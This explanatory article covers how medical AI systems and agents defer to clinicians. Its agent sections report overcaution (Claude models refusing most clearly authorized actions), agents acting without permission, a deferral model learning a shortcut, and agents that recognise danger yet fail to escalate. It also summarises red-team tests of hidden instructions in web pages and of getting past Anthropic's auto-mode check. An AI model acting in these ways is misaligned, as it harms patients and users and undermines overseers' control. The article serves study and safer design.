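| AI hands over 200 cases at random; clinicians err on 8% | 80 | 16 | 96 |

Without deferral, the AI would have made 76 of its 100 errors on the 200 doubtful cases, an error rate of 38%. Handing those cases to clinicians therefore reduces total errors only if the clinicians err on fewer than 38% of them. If they err on 35%, the total is barely lower than if the software had chosen the cases at random. A 35% error rate is plausible even for clinicians who are wrong about only 8% of patients overall, because many cases that are hard for the software are also hard for people.

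Clinicians working without AI would make 80 errors. Deferral results in fewer errors than that if clinicians err on 15% of the doubtful cases, and more if they err on 35%. In both scenarios, 24 wrong answers reach patients unreviewed.

A model that is less accurate than a clinician can still be useful if it defers some cases. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated this with stored mammograms from 4,463 women with cancer and about 100,000 without. On its own, the AI caught a share of cancers 2.6 percentage points lower than a radiologist's and was also worse at clearing healthy women. When the AI decided only the 63% of examinations it was most confident about and left the rest to the radiologist, the combination caught a share of cancers 2.6 points higher than the radiologist's and was better at clearing healthy women.

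### Weighing the AI against the clinician

Chow's rule charges the same price for every handover, however good or bad the clinician is at that kind of case. *Learning to defer* puts the clinician's own chance of error in its place. Developers train the system to minimize the average of two losses: the AI's error on the cases it answers, and the clinician's error plus the cost of her time, t, on the cases it hands over. For a single case, that means handing over when

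**chance that the AI is wrong > chance that the clinician is wrong + t**

If t is 0.02 and clinicians err on 8% of all cases, the average penalty for a handover is 0.1, the same as d in the example of Chow's rule. If the AI has a 30% chance of misreading a faint scan and the clinician has a 40% chance, Chow's rule sends the scan to the clinician, while learning to defer leaves it with the AI. If the AI has an 8% chance of misreading a scan and the clinician has a 1% chance, Chow's rule leaves the scan with the AI, while learning to defer sends it to the clinician.

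*Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* describes CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system that Google DeepMind and Google Research published in 2023. To learn where clinicians go wrong, it needs the diagnostic AI's predictions on a set of images, clinicians' diagnoses of the same images and the true diagnoses. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that CoDoC cut false positives by 25% on a large set of British mammograms. It missed no more cancers than the usual British arrangement of two readers and an arbitrator, and it would have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

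On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC improved results with three of five commercial AI systems. With the other two, no deferral rule could have produced a significant improvement. A system's confidence score can guide deferral only if it separates the cases where the AI does better than the clinician from those where it doesn't.

A different method adds "hand over" to the list of answers that a model can give. In ordinary training, the penalty for each case is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested a version that gives partial credit for handing over:

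**penalty = −α log P(right answer) − (1 − α) log[P(right answer) + P(hand over)]**

Suppose an eye has glaucoma, α is 0.5, and the model gives glaucoma a probability of 20%. If the model gives the other 80% to "healthy", the penalty is 1.61. If it gives 70% to "hand over" and 10% to "healthy", the penalty is 0.86, so training rewards a model for handing over cases it would get wrong. Raising α reduces the incentive to hand over. Because α is a constant, this version doesn't use the clinician's record on each kind of case.

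Wundram and Baumgartner compared this method and another learned method with five ways of estimating a model's uncertainty. They used about 101,000 photographs of the back of the eye, 3% of which showed glaucoma. The simplest estimate was the model's own probability. The other four came from running ten variants of the network on each image and measuring how much their answers differed. If a method hands the right images to a clinician, accuracy on the remaining ones should rise as it hands over more.

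Both learned methods started well, but their accuracy on the remaining images began to fall once they had handed over about 15% for one method and 40% for the other. One had learned a shortcut and mostly handed over eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Three of the uncertainty estimates improved accuracy as expected, including the simplest one, and one made it worse.

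The researchers then blurred the test images or added noise to imitate unfamiliar input. With noise, only two uncertainty estimates still worked properly, and one of those gave values too small to set a practical threshold. The best estimate, SWAG, averages over versions of the network from its training. None of the models classified glaucoma acceptably on photographs from a camera that the training data didn't include, so there was no point in testing deferral on them.

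This evidence favors estimating uncertainty over learning to defer, but it covers only one disease and two learned methods. No clinician took part, and most of the models found only about half of the glaucoma cases even before deferral.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Under Chow's rule, the AI would not have handed over the case of the newborn in the earlier example. The model, trained on adults, gave the baby a 99.5% chance of severe illness, so its estimated chance of error was only 0.5%. A detector of unfamiliar inputs instead measures how far the patient is from the training data, whatever the model's answer. If the adults in that data breathed 20 times a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 4, the baby's rate of 45 is more than six standard deviations above the average, and the system should hand over the case.

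Real detectors do this with many features at once. Some measure the distance between a new image and the training images in the network's internal representation. Others use a second network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images, and flag an image when the rebuilt copy differs greatly from the original.

A detector also produces false alarms. Truly unfamiliar scans are rare, so most of its flags may be false, as with software that marks the few errors of an accurate AI. Staff may then start dismissing the flags.

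Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also an unreliable way to find errors. A harmless change in a scanner's settings can trigger the detector on every image, while the discharge agent's mistaken weight of 80 kg would pass because many adults weigh that much. A detector that checks one patient at a time also cannot detect that a disease has become rarer, since each patient still looks ordinary.

### Conformal prediction

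*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible diagnoses, with a guarantee that the set will contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Developers start with calibration cases, which have known diagnoses and played no part in training. For each one they calculate a score:

**score = 1 − probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis**

They sort the n scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 99 calibration cases, that is the 90th score. If that score is 0.75, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 25%.

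If the system assigns a scan a 93% probability of pneumonia, its set of possible diagnoses contains only pneumonia, and it can answer. If it assigns 60% to pneumonia and 30% to tuberculosis, the set contains both, and it can hand the scan to a doctor along with the two diagnoses to consider.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new patient is drawn from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, her score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are uncalibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

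However, the argument requires the new patient to be interchangeable with the calibration patients, which stops being true when a hospital buys a different scanner or uses a threshold from another hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its mammography AI at 12 British sites, without letting it affect care, the images differed enough from earlier ones that the team had to recalibrate the threshold.

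The 90% is also an average over all patients. The set could contain the right diagnosis for 95% of people with common diseases and 50% of people with rare ones. The guarantee doesn't apply separately to the cases the AI answers by itself. Suppose the system gives a single diagnosis for 800 of 1,000 patients and hands over 200. The guarantee allows about 100 sets that miss the true diagnosis. If all of them are among the 800, the AI is wrong on about 12.5% of the cases that nobody reviews.

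A stricter risk target means people must review more cases. *SCOUT* (2026) describes software that finds the tissue on pathology slides and flags slides where it may have failed. At a target risk of 10%, it flagged 31.4% of slides and left unflagged failures in 11 of 113 groups of slides, compared with an average of 16 if it had flagged slides at random. At a target of 5%, only three groups had unflagged failures, but people would have had to review 69% of slides.

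### How uncertain is a language model?

A language model writes its diagnosis as text, so developers need some other way to find out how likely it is to be right. There are three common methods:

- They can read off the probability that the model gave to each word as it wrote the diagnosis. This reflects how natural the wording is as well as whether the medicine is right.
- They can ask the model for a number, although such self-reports are usually overconfident.
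- They can run the same case several times and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, using Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. In simulated consultations, the model took a history, ordered tests and submitted a diagnosis, which was right in 84% of 551 acute cases. The researchers ranked the cases by each measure of confidence and accepted the half with the highest confidence without review.

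Among the cases accepted based on the model's word probabilities, 89.8% of the diagnoses were right. When the researchers instead ran each consultation five times and favored cases where the runs agreed, 98.9% were right, but the hospital would need five times the computing power. Asking the model to give its confidence as a number produced no clear cutoff, because it rated more than 60% of cases at exactly 1.0 or 0.95. Which cases made the top half therefore depended on how the researchers broke ties.

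The paper's own method asks the same model whether the evidence collected is enough to make a diagnosis. It hides the model's earlier diagnosis and reasoning, because a model that sees its own persuasive argument may rate the case too highly. The model chooses among five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient", and the software turns its probabilities for these levels into a score. This method also reached 98.9%, with one consultation per case. The half of cases it sent to clinicians included 85 of the model's 88 errors.

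Before using any threshold, the hospital tests it on up to 300 of its own cases. The system may accept half of its cases only if the lower end of a confidence range for the share of right answers is at least 95%. If consulting the system once per case fails this test, the hospital tries five runs per case. If those fail too, clinicians review everything. With 150 accepted test cases, the rule allows up to three errors. At a target of 98%, one error fails the test, so tests at that target usually ended with clinicians reviewing everything.

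The protocol often did not allow the AI to work alone, which may be its most useful result. On a set of cases from many specialties, only 55.5% of the diagnoses in the accepted half were right. Replacing the diagnostic model with a much larger one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, raised the figure to 86.1%, still below the target. In records of liver cancer patients, the same figure fell from 98.9% to 84.6% when the researchers removed the imaging results. Running the model five times didn't help there, because it made the same wrong diagnosis each time.

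Agreement among runs therefore detects inconsistent diagnoses but not an error that the model repeats in every run. Looking only at the evidence misses inconsistency. One patient with an inflamed gallbladder got a high score of 0.853 because the evidence was good, but the model misread that evidence in the first run and diagnosed the patient correctly in the other four.

Other systems combine several signals. The rule in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) hands a case to a clinician if the model's confidence is low, the symptoms don't support the diagnosis, or the language of the notes makes a misreading likely. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) lets a model answer "unknown" when it checks a medical claim. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 had lower confidence when they gave that answer. The system then looks up the uncertain claims in a database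 of medical terms rather than sending them straight to a clinician.

Better signals can reduce the number of cases clinicians have to read. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) ranked 136 patients' records by how well the evidence supported the model's answer. Clinicians had to review 46% of the patients to bring the remaining error down to 5%, compared with 62% if they had started with the cases where the model reported the least confidence and 82% if they had picked cases at random.

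A trial of a second system called SCOUT, unrelated to the software for pathology slides, tested this idea with clinicians. According to Tundra Space's *Prospective Evaluation of a Model-Agnostic Meta-Verification Framework (SCOUT)*, the system combines disagreement between models, inconsistency between runs of one model, and a critique of the model's reasoning. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Scalable Clinical Oversight of Large Language Models Via Uncertainty Triangulation* describes a randomized crossover trial in which the same readers work with both SCOUT's selection and standard manual review, to test whether SCOUT can save time in diagnosing types of coronary heart disease without reducing accuracy.

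ESC's *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (2026), a talk given by a researcher from Fuwai Hospital in Beijing at a cardiology congress in August 2026, reports that accuracy held up when clinicians reviewed only half of the outputs. The trial had a registered enrollment of seven and was due to last ten days. The result is encouraging for coronary heart disease, but the trial was too small to show how often a dangerous case would end up in the unread half.

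### What clinicians do when the AI withholds an answer

Simulations of deferral usually assume that clinicians who receive a case from the AI decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Like an earlier study by Sarah Jabbour's group, which showed that explanations didn't protect clinicians from a biased model, it used patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia (treated with antibiotics), heart failure (diuretics), chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (steroids), any combination of these or none.

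Each clinician read nine cases, the first three without AI to measure their unaided performance. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions and 134 to see only some. In the second group, the screen showed "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction, while the predictions for the other conditions stayed visible. Before continuing, this group had to confirm that a withheld prediction does not indicate whether the patient has the condition.

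The researchers used the true diagnoses, rather than a real method for detecting doubtful predictions, to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, so that about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. The table covers only treatment decisions for which the AI's prediction was withheld or would have been.

| Setting | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
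|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI's predictions shown, nearly all wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI's predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The wrong predictions had lowered accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them recovered 5. The remaining 7-point gap from unaided accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Clinicians went back to their usual rate of unneeded treatment, but they missed 42 of every 100 treatments that patients needed, compared with 31 without AI, and that difference was significant. The researchers point out that missed treatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

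Telling clinicians that the AI has no answer therefore affects their decisions. They may have read "the model defers to you" as a mild "no". If the screen lists pneumonia as likely and leaves heart failure blank, pneumonia may also come to mind more easily and seem to explain the whole case. The study can't distinguish between these two explanations. Clinicians rated the cases slightly harder when the AI withheld predictions, so the message did not simply reassure them.

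The 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before recovered all of their lost accuracy, and their rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI. Among the 181 who hadn't used such tools, the rate rose by 13 points. Experience with these tools might teach people what a deferral means, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably. Among physicians overall, the rate rose by 11 points, about as much as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

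These were written cases in an online survey, without the pressure of a real ward. The choice of which predictions to withhold was also much more accurate than a hospital could expect. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong, whereas only 31% of the diagnoses sent to clinicians in Qiu and colleagues' acute cases were wrong. A real system would withhold many more correct predictions, and clinicians would lose the help those might have given.

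A simulation that assumes clinicians err on 15% of the handed-over cases predicts 54 errors across the 1,000 cases. If the handover message raises their error rate to 20%, the total is 64. The system still makes fewer errors than the AI alone, but the improvement is smaller than the simulation predicted.

### Software that asks for a second look

In the reverse arrangement, the clinician decides first and the software interrupts only if its result strongly contradicts that decision. The PRAIM study tested this on a large scale in German breast screening. Two radiologists there normally read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

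*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers about 462,000 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara's AI sorted the examinations into three groups. It tagged clearly unsuspicious ones as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist and gave no opinion on uncertain ones. For highly suspicious ones, it used a *safety net*. The radiologist first read the images without help, and an alert appeared only if she called them unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious region and prompted her to review her decision.

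Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software showed this alert 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every eleven alerts. The alert adds little to a radiologist's workload because it appears in fewer than 1% of examinations and marks the spot to check. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with the alert, compared with 30 seconds on the uncertain ones.

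The heart-sound experiment also made half of its participants answer first, and it didn't help them. But in that experiment the AI was failing and responded to every answer. The safety net appears only when the AI is very confident, so a disagreement is usually informative.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also recalled slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, so the groups were not randomized. The adjustment accounted for which radiologists read the images and what the AI predicted, and a check for remaining bias found almost none. A second radiologist also read the images and would probably have found some of the 204 cancers anyway.

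The "normal" tag may make the safety net less effective. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and found 20 cancers in about 155,000 of them. Radiologists in the control group, who couldn't see the tags, found cancers at nearly twice that rate, with 25 in about 107,000 examinations that the AI would have tagged normal. The cancer counts are small and the radiologists' choices could explain the gap, but it is what one would expect if people look less carefully after reading "normal".

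Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody read the tagged examinations, which made up 56.7% of the total, the detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than without AI and recalls would be 15% lower.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has built a similar safeguard with a language model. In the first version of its AI Consult tool, clinicians had to press a button to send the patient's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which suggested diagnoses, tests and treatment (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). They could choose among four kinds of feedback (*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). Clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025).

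A clinician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to press a button for advice. Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run in the background and check the record at set points in the visit, such as after the clinician enters the vital signs or the history. It raises a red alert when it finds a serious problem.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the automatic tool in a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics. They assigned 52 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with it and 51 to work without it. These officers saw 9,691 participating patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

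Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial found no significant benefit, and the true effect could be anything from about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Failures were rarer than expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect.

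Experts reviewing 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers who had the tool. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits at Penda found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with an almost identical version of the tool. Better notes may not lead to better health within two weeks, because many of these patients had infections that would probably have cleared up anyway.

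The researchers also had experts examine 1,000 red alerts, and the experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's choice clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases. These officers often did not fully act on sound advice, which is the opposite of accepting whatever an AI tells them.

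## Agents that pause before they act

When a diagnostic system withholds an answer, a clinician can take over before anything happens to the patient. An agent, however, may already have taken several actions by the time a reason for doubt arises, so a useful pause has to come between actions.

### Why agents keep going

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, use the term *compliance bias* for agents' incentive to proceed even when they lack the information or permission to do so safely. They trace it first to training. People who rate a model's answers tend to prefer confident ones that complete the task, and developers train the model on those ratings. The same training that makes a chatbot's answers agreeable makes an agent inclined to go along with requests.

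Benchmarks add to the incentive. Suppose a hospital has two patients called Maria Lopez, and a test asks an agent to update the allergy list of one of them. An agent that picks one at random gets half the credit on average. If the test gives no credit for asking which patient is meant, an agent that asks gets nothing, so a developer who wants a high score will prefer the one that guesses. AgentBench, a widely used test, scores its database tasks by comparing the final table with the correct one, so a lucky guess scores the same as a careful check. Some tests of web agents give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

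Companies then track how many tasks their agents complete and in how few turns, which makes every question an agent asks look inefficient. The harm from a wrong action often appears later, when nobody connects it to the agent.

This account is plausible, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian didn't measure how much training or benchmarks change an agent's behavior. It also doesn't explain one of their results, that two of Anthropic's Claude models refused most of the actions users had clearly authorized, even without a safety instruction. The paper calls this a second form of compliance bias, but an incentive to proceed can't have caused these refusals.

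### A missing kidney result

The proposed remedy is *informed abstention*, a pause that blocks only the next action, identifies the unmet condition, and leads to a specific next step. Software outside the model checks the conditions whenever the agent tries to use a tool. The agent can't skip the check, and a malicious document can't turn it off by misleading the model.

Suppose the discharge agent from the earlier example is about to prescribe a blood thinner that the kidneys clear from the body. If the patient's kidneys work poorly, the drug can build up at the usual dose and cause bleeding. Her record has no kidney-function result.

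1. **A missing input.** The hospital has set up the prescribing tool to require a result from the past week. The field is empty, so the software blocks the prescription. The agent asks the nurse for a kidney result, and adds that it will prescribe the blood thinner once it has one.
2. **A state the agent can't verify.** The nurse replies that she sent a blood sample this morning, but the laboratory system shows no result. The agent checks the system once more. If there is still nothing, it hands the case to the doctor, with an account of what it tried and what she needs to decide.
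3. **An absent authorization.** The result arrives and shows poor kidney function, so the agent calculates a lower dose than the doctor ordered. It prepares the new prescription, shows her the old dose, the new dose and the result, and waits for her to approve that prescription.

Each pause leaves a record of the unmet condition, what the agent did about it and how it ended.

The first step catches only errors that someone has written a rule for. The wrong weight in the earlier example would pass because the field contained a number. A rule that accepts only weights measured in the past day would catch it, but someone has to think of that rule in advance, and of similar ones for every other tool. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think a small team can manage this for a limited set of tools, but they see it as a serious burden for an organization with hundreds.

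### The 144 scenarios

They tested the idea on agents built from seven models, in simulated personnel and server-management work. In 120 scenarios the agent lacked something it needed, such as when a user asked for a bonus for Sarah and the company employed two Sarahs. In the other 24 the user had given explicit approval, so the correct action was to go ahead.

Each model ran under three conditions: no safety policy, a written instruction to avoid guessing and confirm sensitive actions, and the software checks. The table shows four of the seven models. Each cell gives the share of hazardous actions blocked, then the share of authorized actions completed.

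| Model | No policy | Written instruction | Software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Across all seven models, the checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and let through 75% to 92% of authorized ones. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining hazardous cases to agents that refused without trying to use a tool. The software had nothing to block in those cases, and the refusals, though harmless, left no record.

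Differences between the prompts make the comparison in the table less reliable. The "no policy" prompt told agents to proceed efficiently and "not delay", which would push any model toward acting. The prompt for the software checks told agents not to ask again once the user had confirmed, but the written-instruction prompt didn't. GPT-4o's jump from 4% to 92% of authorized actions may therefore be due in large part to that one sentence.

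The test set is also small. The researchers wrote 24 original scenarios and had a model paraphrase each one five times, so the 24 authorized cases are variations on only four requests. They wrote the scenarios around the same three kinds of gap that the software checks for, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of hazards. None of the scenarios involved healthcare.

Even people find the third kind of gap hard to judge. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether an agent had permission for each of 106 changes to office records. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and for 28 changes they reached no clear majority. Such cases would probably be more common in a hospital, where a doctor may approve something in a corridor.

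### Agents that see the danger and don't call for help

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested how agents hand cases over to people. They wrote 40 healthcare scenarios, such as a portal message about a wound after surgery, and turned them into 400 short episodes. Each scenario had a clean version and four altered ones, one each with a missing fact, an outdated summary, two conflicting sources, or a warning sign that arrived after the request. The agent had to answer, ask for clarification, decline, or escalate to a person.

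The five models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The best one chose an acceptable action in 97% of clean episodes but only 78% of those with a conflict. Even when told to look for missing or conflicting information and to treat a missed escalation as the worse error, the models missed 32% to 97% of the escalations they should have made.

In many failures the model recognized the danger and still chose the wrong action. One request to give a patient potassium was based on a low morning reading, but a newer result was high. If the newer result was right, more potassium could be dangerous. Google's Gemma model identified this risk in its stated reason, but declined the request with 95% confidence instead of alerting anyone. In another case, a patient due for a refill of thyroid medicine turned out to have palpitations, tremor and weight loss. Gemma named these as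 signs of too much thyroid hormone, but responded with a clarifying question.

The extra safety instructions lowered Gemma's share of correct escalations from 64% to 52%, because the model asked more questions when it should have called a clinician.

Zheng and colleagues then added a simple program that overrides the model. It searches the text for phrases that suggest conflict, missing information or high risk, and escalates when their total score is high enough. This cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but the program also escalated 7% to 17% of the episodes that didn't need escalation. One rule, meant to find numb arms, matched the words "pharmacy, lot number" because they contain "arm" and "numb".

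The program depended on exact wording. It recognized all 30 trigger phrases the researchers tried but none of 30 paraphrases, so it responded to "shortness of breath" but not to "dyspnea", the medical term for the same thing. A method that compares meanings instead of words recognized nine of ten paraphrased danger signs, but only three of ten paraphrases about missing information.

One researcher decided which actions were correct, and no clinician checked those decisions. The benchmark includes none of the most capable current models, which may have lower miss rates. Its finding that a model can do well on clean cases and badly on altered ones is harder to dismiss, because each altered case differs from its clean version in only one respect.

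### Concern that builds over hours

A program that escalates only above a fixed score gives no warning when a patient is just below it. In *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026) instead gave an agent a memory of how a patient on a surgical ward had been doing. Each hour, a formula uses vital signs, mental state and urine output to rate the pressure to escalate from 0 to 1. The agent watches the patient more closely from 0.4 and escalates from 0.6.

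Low blood pressure and low oxygen together give 0.52. Fast breathing as well gives 0.68, and an agent without memory escalates at once. The simpler of the two designs with memory averages the new reading with the past:

**pressure now = 0.3 × this hour's reading + 0.7 × last hour's pressure**

If a patient goes from 0 to 0.68 and stays there, the pressure rises to 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.57 over the first five hours and passes 0.6 only in the seventh. A nurse could see it climbing and act sooner. If nobody is looking, the averaging delays the call for help by six hours.

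On the researchers' simulated patients, the delay was not a problem, and all the designs escalated at similar times. The largest hourly jump in pressure averaged 0.38 without memory, 0.13 with simple averaging, and 0.22 with the more complex design that the researchers favor. That design is meant to respond faster to deterioration than to recovery, but its formula as printed also makes it respond faster when urgency falls, which happens when a patient gets better.

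No clinician took part, so nobody knows whether a rising curve would prompt a nurse to act earlier. The CONCERN trial is better evidence that displaying a concern score can help, but that score was based on what nurses did, while this one is calculated from vital signs using fixed weights.

### Decide, ask or defer

A doctor who can't yet make a diagnosis may need one more fact or a colleague's help. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) let models from the Qwen, Gemini and GPT families diagnose a patient, ask for one more piece of information, or hand the patient to a clinician. It tested them on 50 synthetic patients, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence revealed, for a total of 200 situations. The models had no information about how much evidence remained.

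At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. When given all the evidence, Gemini made a diagnosis for 92% of patients, while Qwen asked for more information about half of them, though there was none left. A hospital that swapped one model for another could therefore get very different numbers of questions and handovers with no change in its patients.

Qwen's questions didn't clearly help it. It made a diagnosis 68% of the time after an answer to a question it chose, and 57% of the time after an answer to a random question. About 65% of the diagnoses were right when it chose the question, and 67% when the question was random. Choosing the question may have made the model readier to decide without making its decision more likely to be right.

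Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only the options to diagnose or abstain, and it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask questions, it made about 78 correct and 30 wrong. It avoided 14 of the earlier errors but made nearly as many new ones, and it lost far more correct diagnoses than it gained. Some of those losses occurred because it asked about patients with no more evidence to reveal. A real clinic might be able to answer those questions. The data also don't label which patients the model should have handed over, so they can't show whether its caution was appropriate.

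*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) used tests based on the video game Doom to study fast models that passed their least confident 30% of decisions to a slower reasoning model. Models gained more from this pause when their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Gates on actions that can't be undone

A hospital can avoid having to judge doubt by requiring approval for every action of a certain kind. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a version for software. Agents are allowed to act alone on one type of action at a time, after people have approved about 95% of their requests unchanged. Irreversible actions and those that could do widespread damage always need approval. Each request should include what the reviewer needs to decide and a plan for what happens if nobody answers.

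The 95% figure comes from one practitioner's article, and nobody has measured whether it is safe. It is also a weak test, because Claude Code's users already approve 97% of permission prompts. An agent could pass it and be given independence even if its reviewers had stopped reading the prompts.

What an agent does when it asks for approval and nobody answers matters more in medicine than in software. A coding agent can usually wait until morning. If a doctor goes home without answering a request about a blood thinner, sending the prescription risks a bleed and withholding it risks a clot, so the safer default differs from patient to patient. A fixed waiting period has a similar weakness, because an overnight hold at the pharmacy also delays every patient whose prescription was fine.

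Gates that learn which actions to trust are slow to reduce their requests for approval. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) estimates that a person would have to give 392 approvals before one such gate stopped asking about a common kind of command. The gate also misjudged danger, for example by blocking a command that created a new file because the file's text contained a dangerous-looking pattern.

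### Anthropic's automated check

In Claude Code's "auto mode", Anthropic replaced human approval of the agent's proposed actions with a check by a second model, which blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as the reason for the change. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. Anthropic made the check the default on most of its subscription plans in August 2026, and in October announced that it would extend it to most of its Claude apps.

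Anthropic reports that the check matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. In the experiment with planted commands, testers refused 13.6% of them and the check stopped 89%. The check blocked 800 planted commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had refused. Its performance didn't decline in long sessions.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, though, and users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from who used which mode and for what.

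Anthropic commissioned two outside firms to test the check against attacks, but neither compared it with a human reviewer. Apollo Research found that the check missed 12% of attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Trajectory Labs tried to take over agents by hiding instructions in web pages and other material, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The check accounts for little of that result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

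The comparison with people therefore rests on the planted commands and the flagged sessions, both of which the developer designed and analyzed. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they were a fair stand-in for users who click through prompts but a poor one for a pharmacist who checks a dose.

Independent tests are less favorable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined auto mode in April, before Anthropic's later improvements, using tasks that left it deliberately unclear how much the user had authorized. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios built from four routine jobs, such as clearing out old files or restarting a service. The requests varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do.

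The agent took 253 actions, and the check missed 81% of the unauthorized ones, according to a summary of *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% in ordinary use, with 0.4% of harmless actions blocked. Much of the gap came from file edits inside the user's own project, which auto mode allowed without sending them to the second model. A model, with some human checking, decided which actions were unauthorized. People often disagree about that, so the 81% is less exact than it looks. The result still shows that a check can miss most unauthorized actions when nobody has made the limits clear.

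*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a security researcher also got past the check in a few small trials in August. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on attacks. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

Prescription errors would be harder to catch with a similar check, because a wrong dose doesn't look dangerous the way a command to delete a database does.

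### What the pauses cost

Checks like these can greatly reduce the number of requests that reach a reviewer. In the earlier example, 100 agents sent 600 requests an hour, which left one reviewer six seconds for each. Suppose that six of the 600 actions lack something they need, and that software blocks 90% of those six. Error rates in the 144-scenario test ranged from 8% to 25%. If the software also wrongly stops 8% of the sound actions, about 53 requests an hour reach the reviewer, and she has 68 seconds for each. At 25%, about 154 requests reach her, and she has 23 seconds for each.

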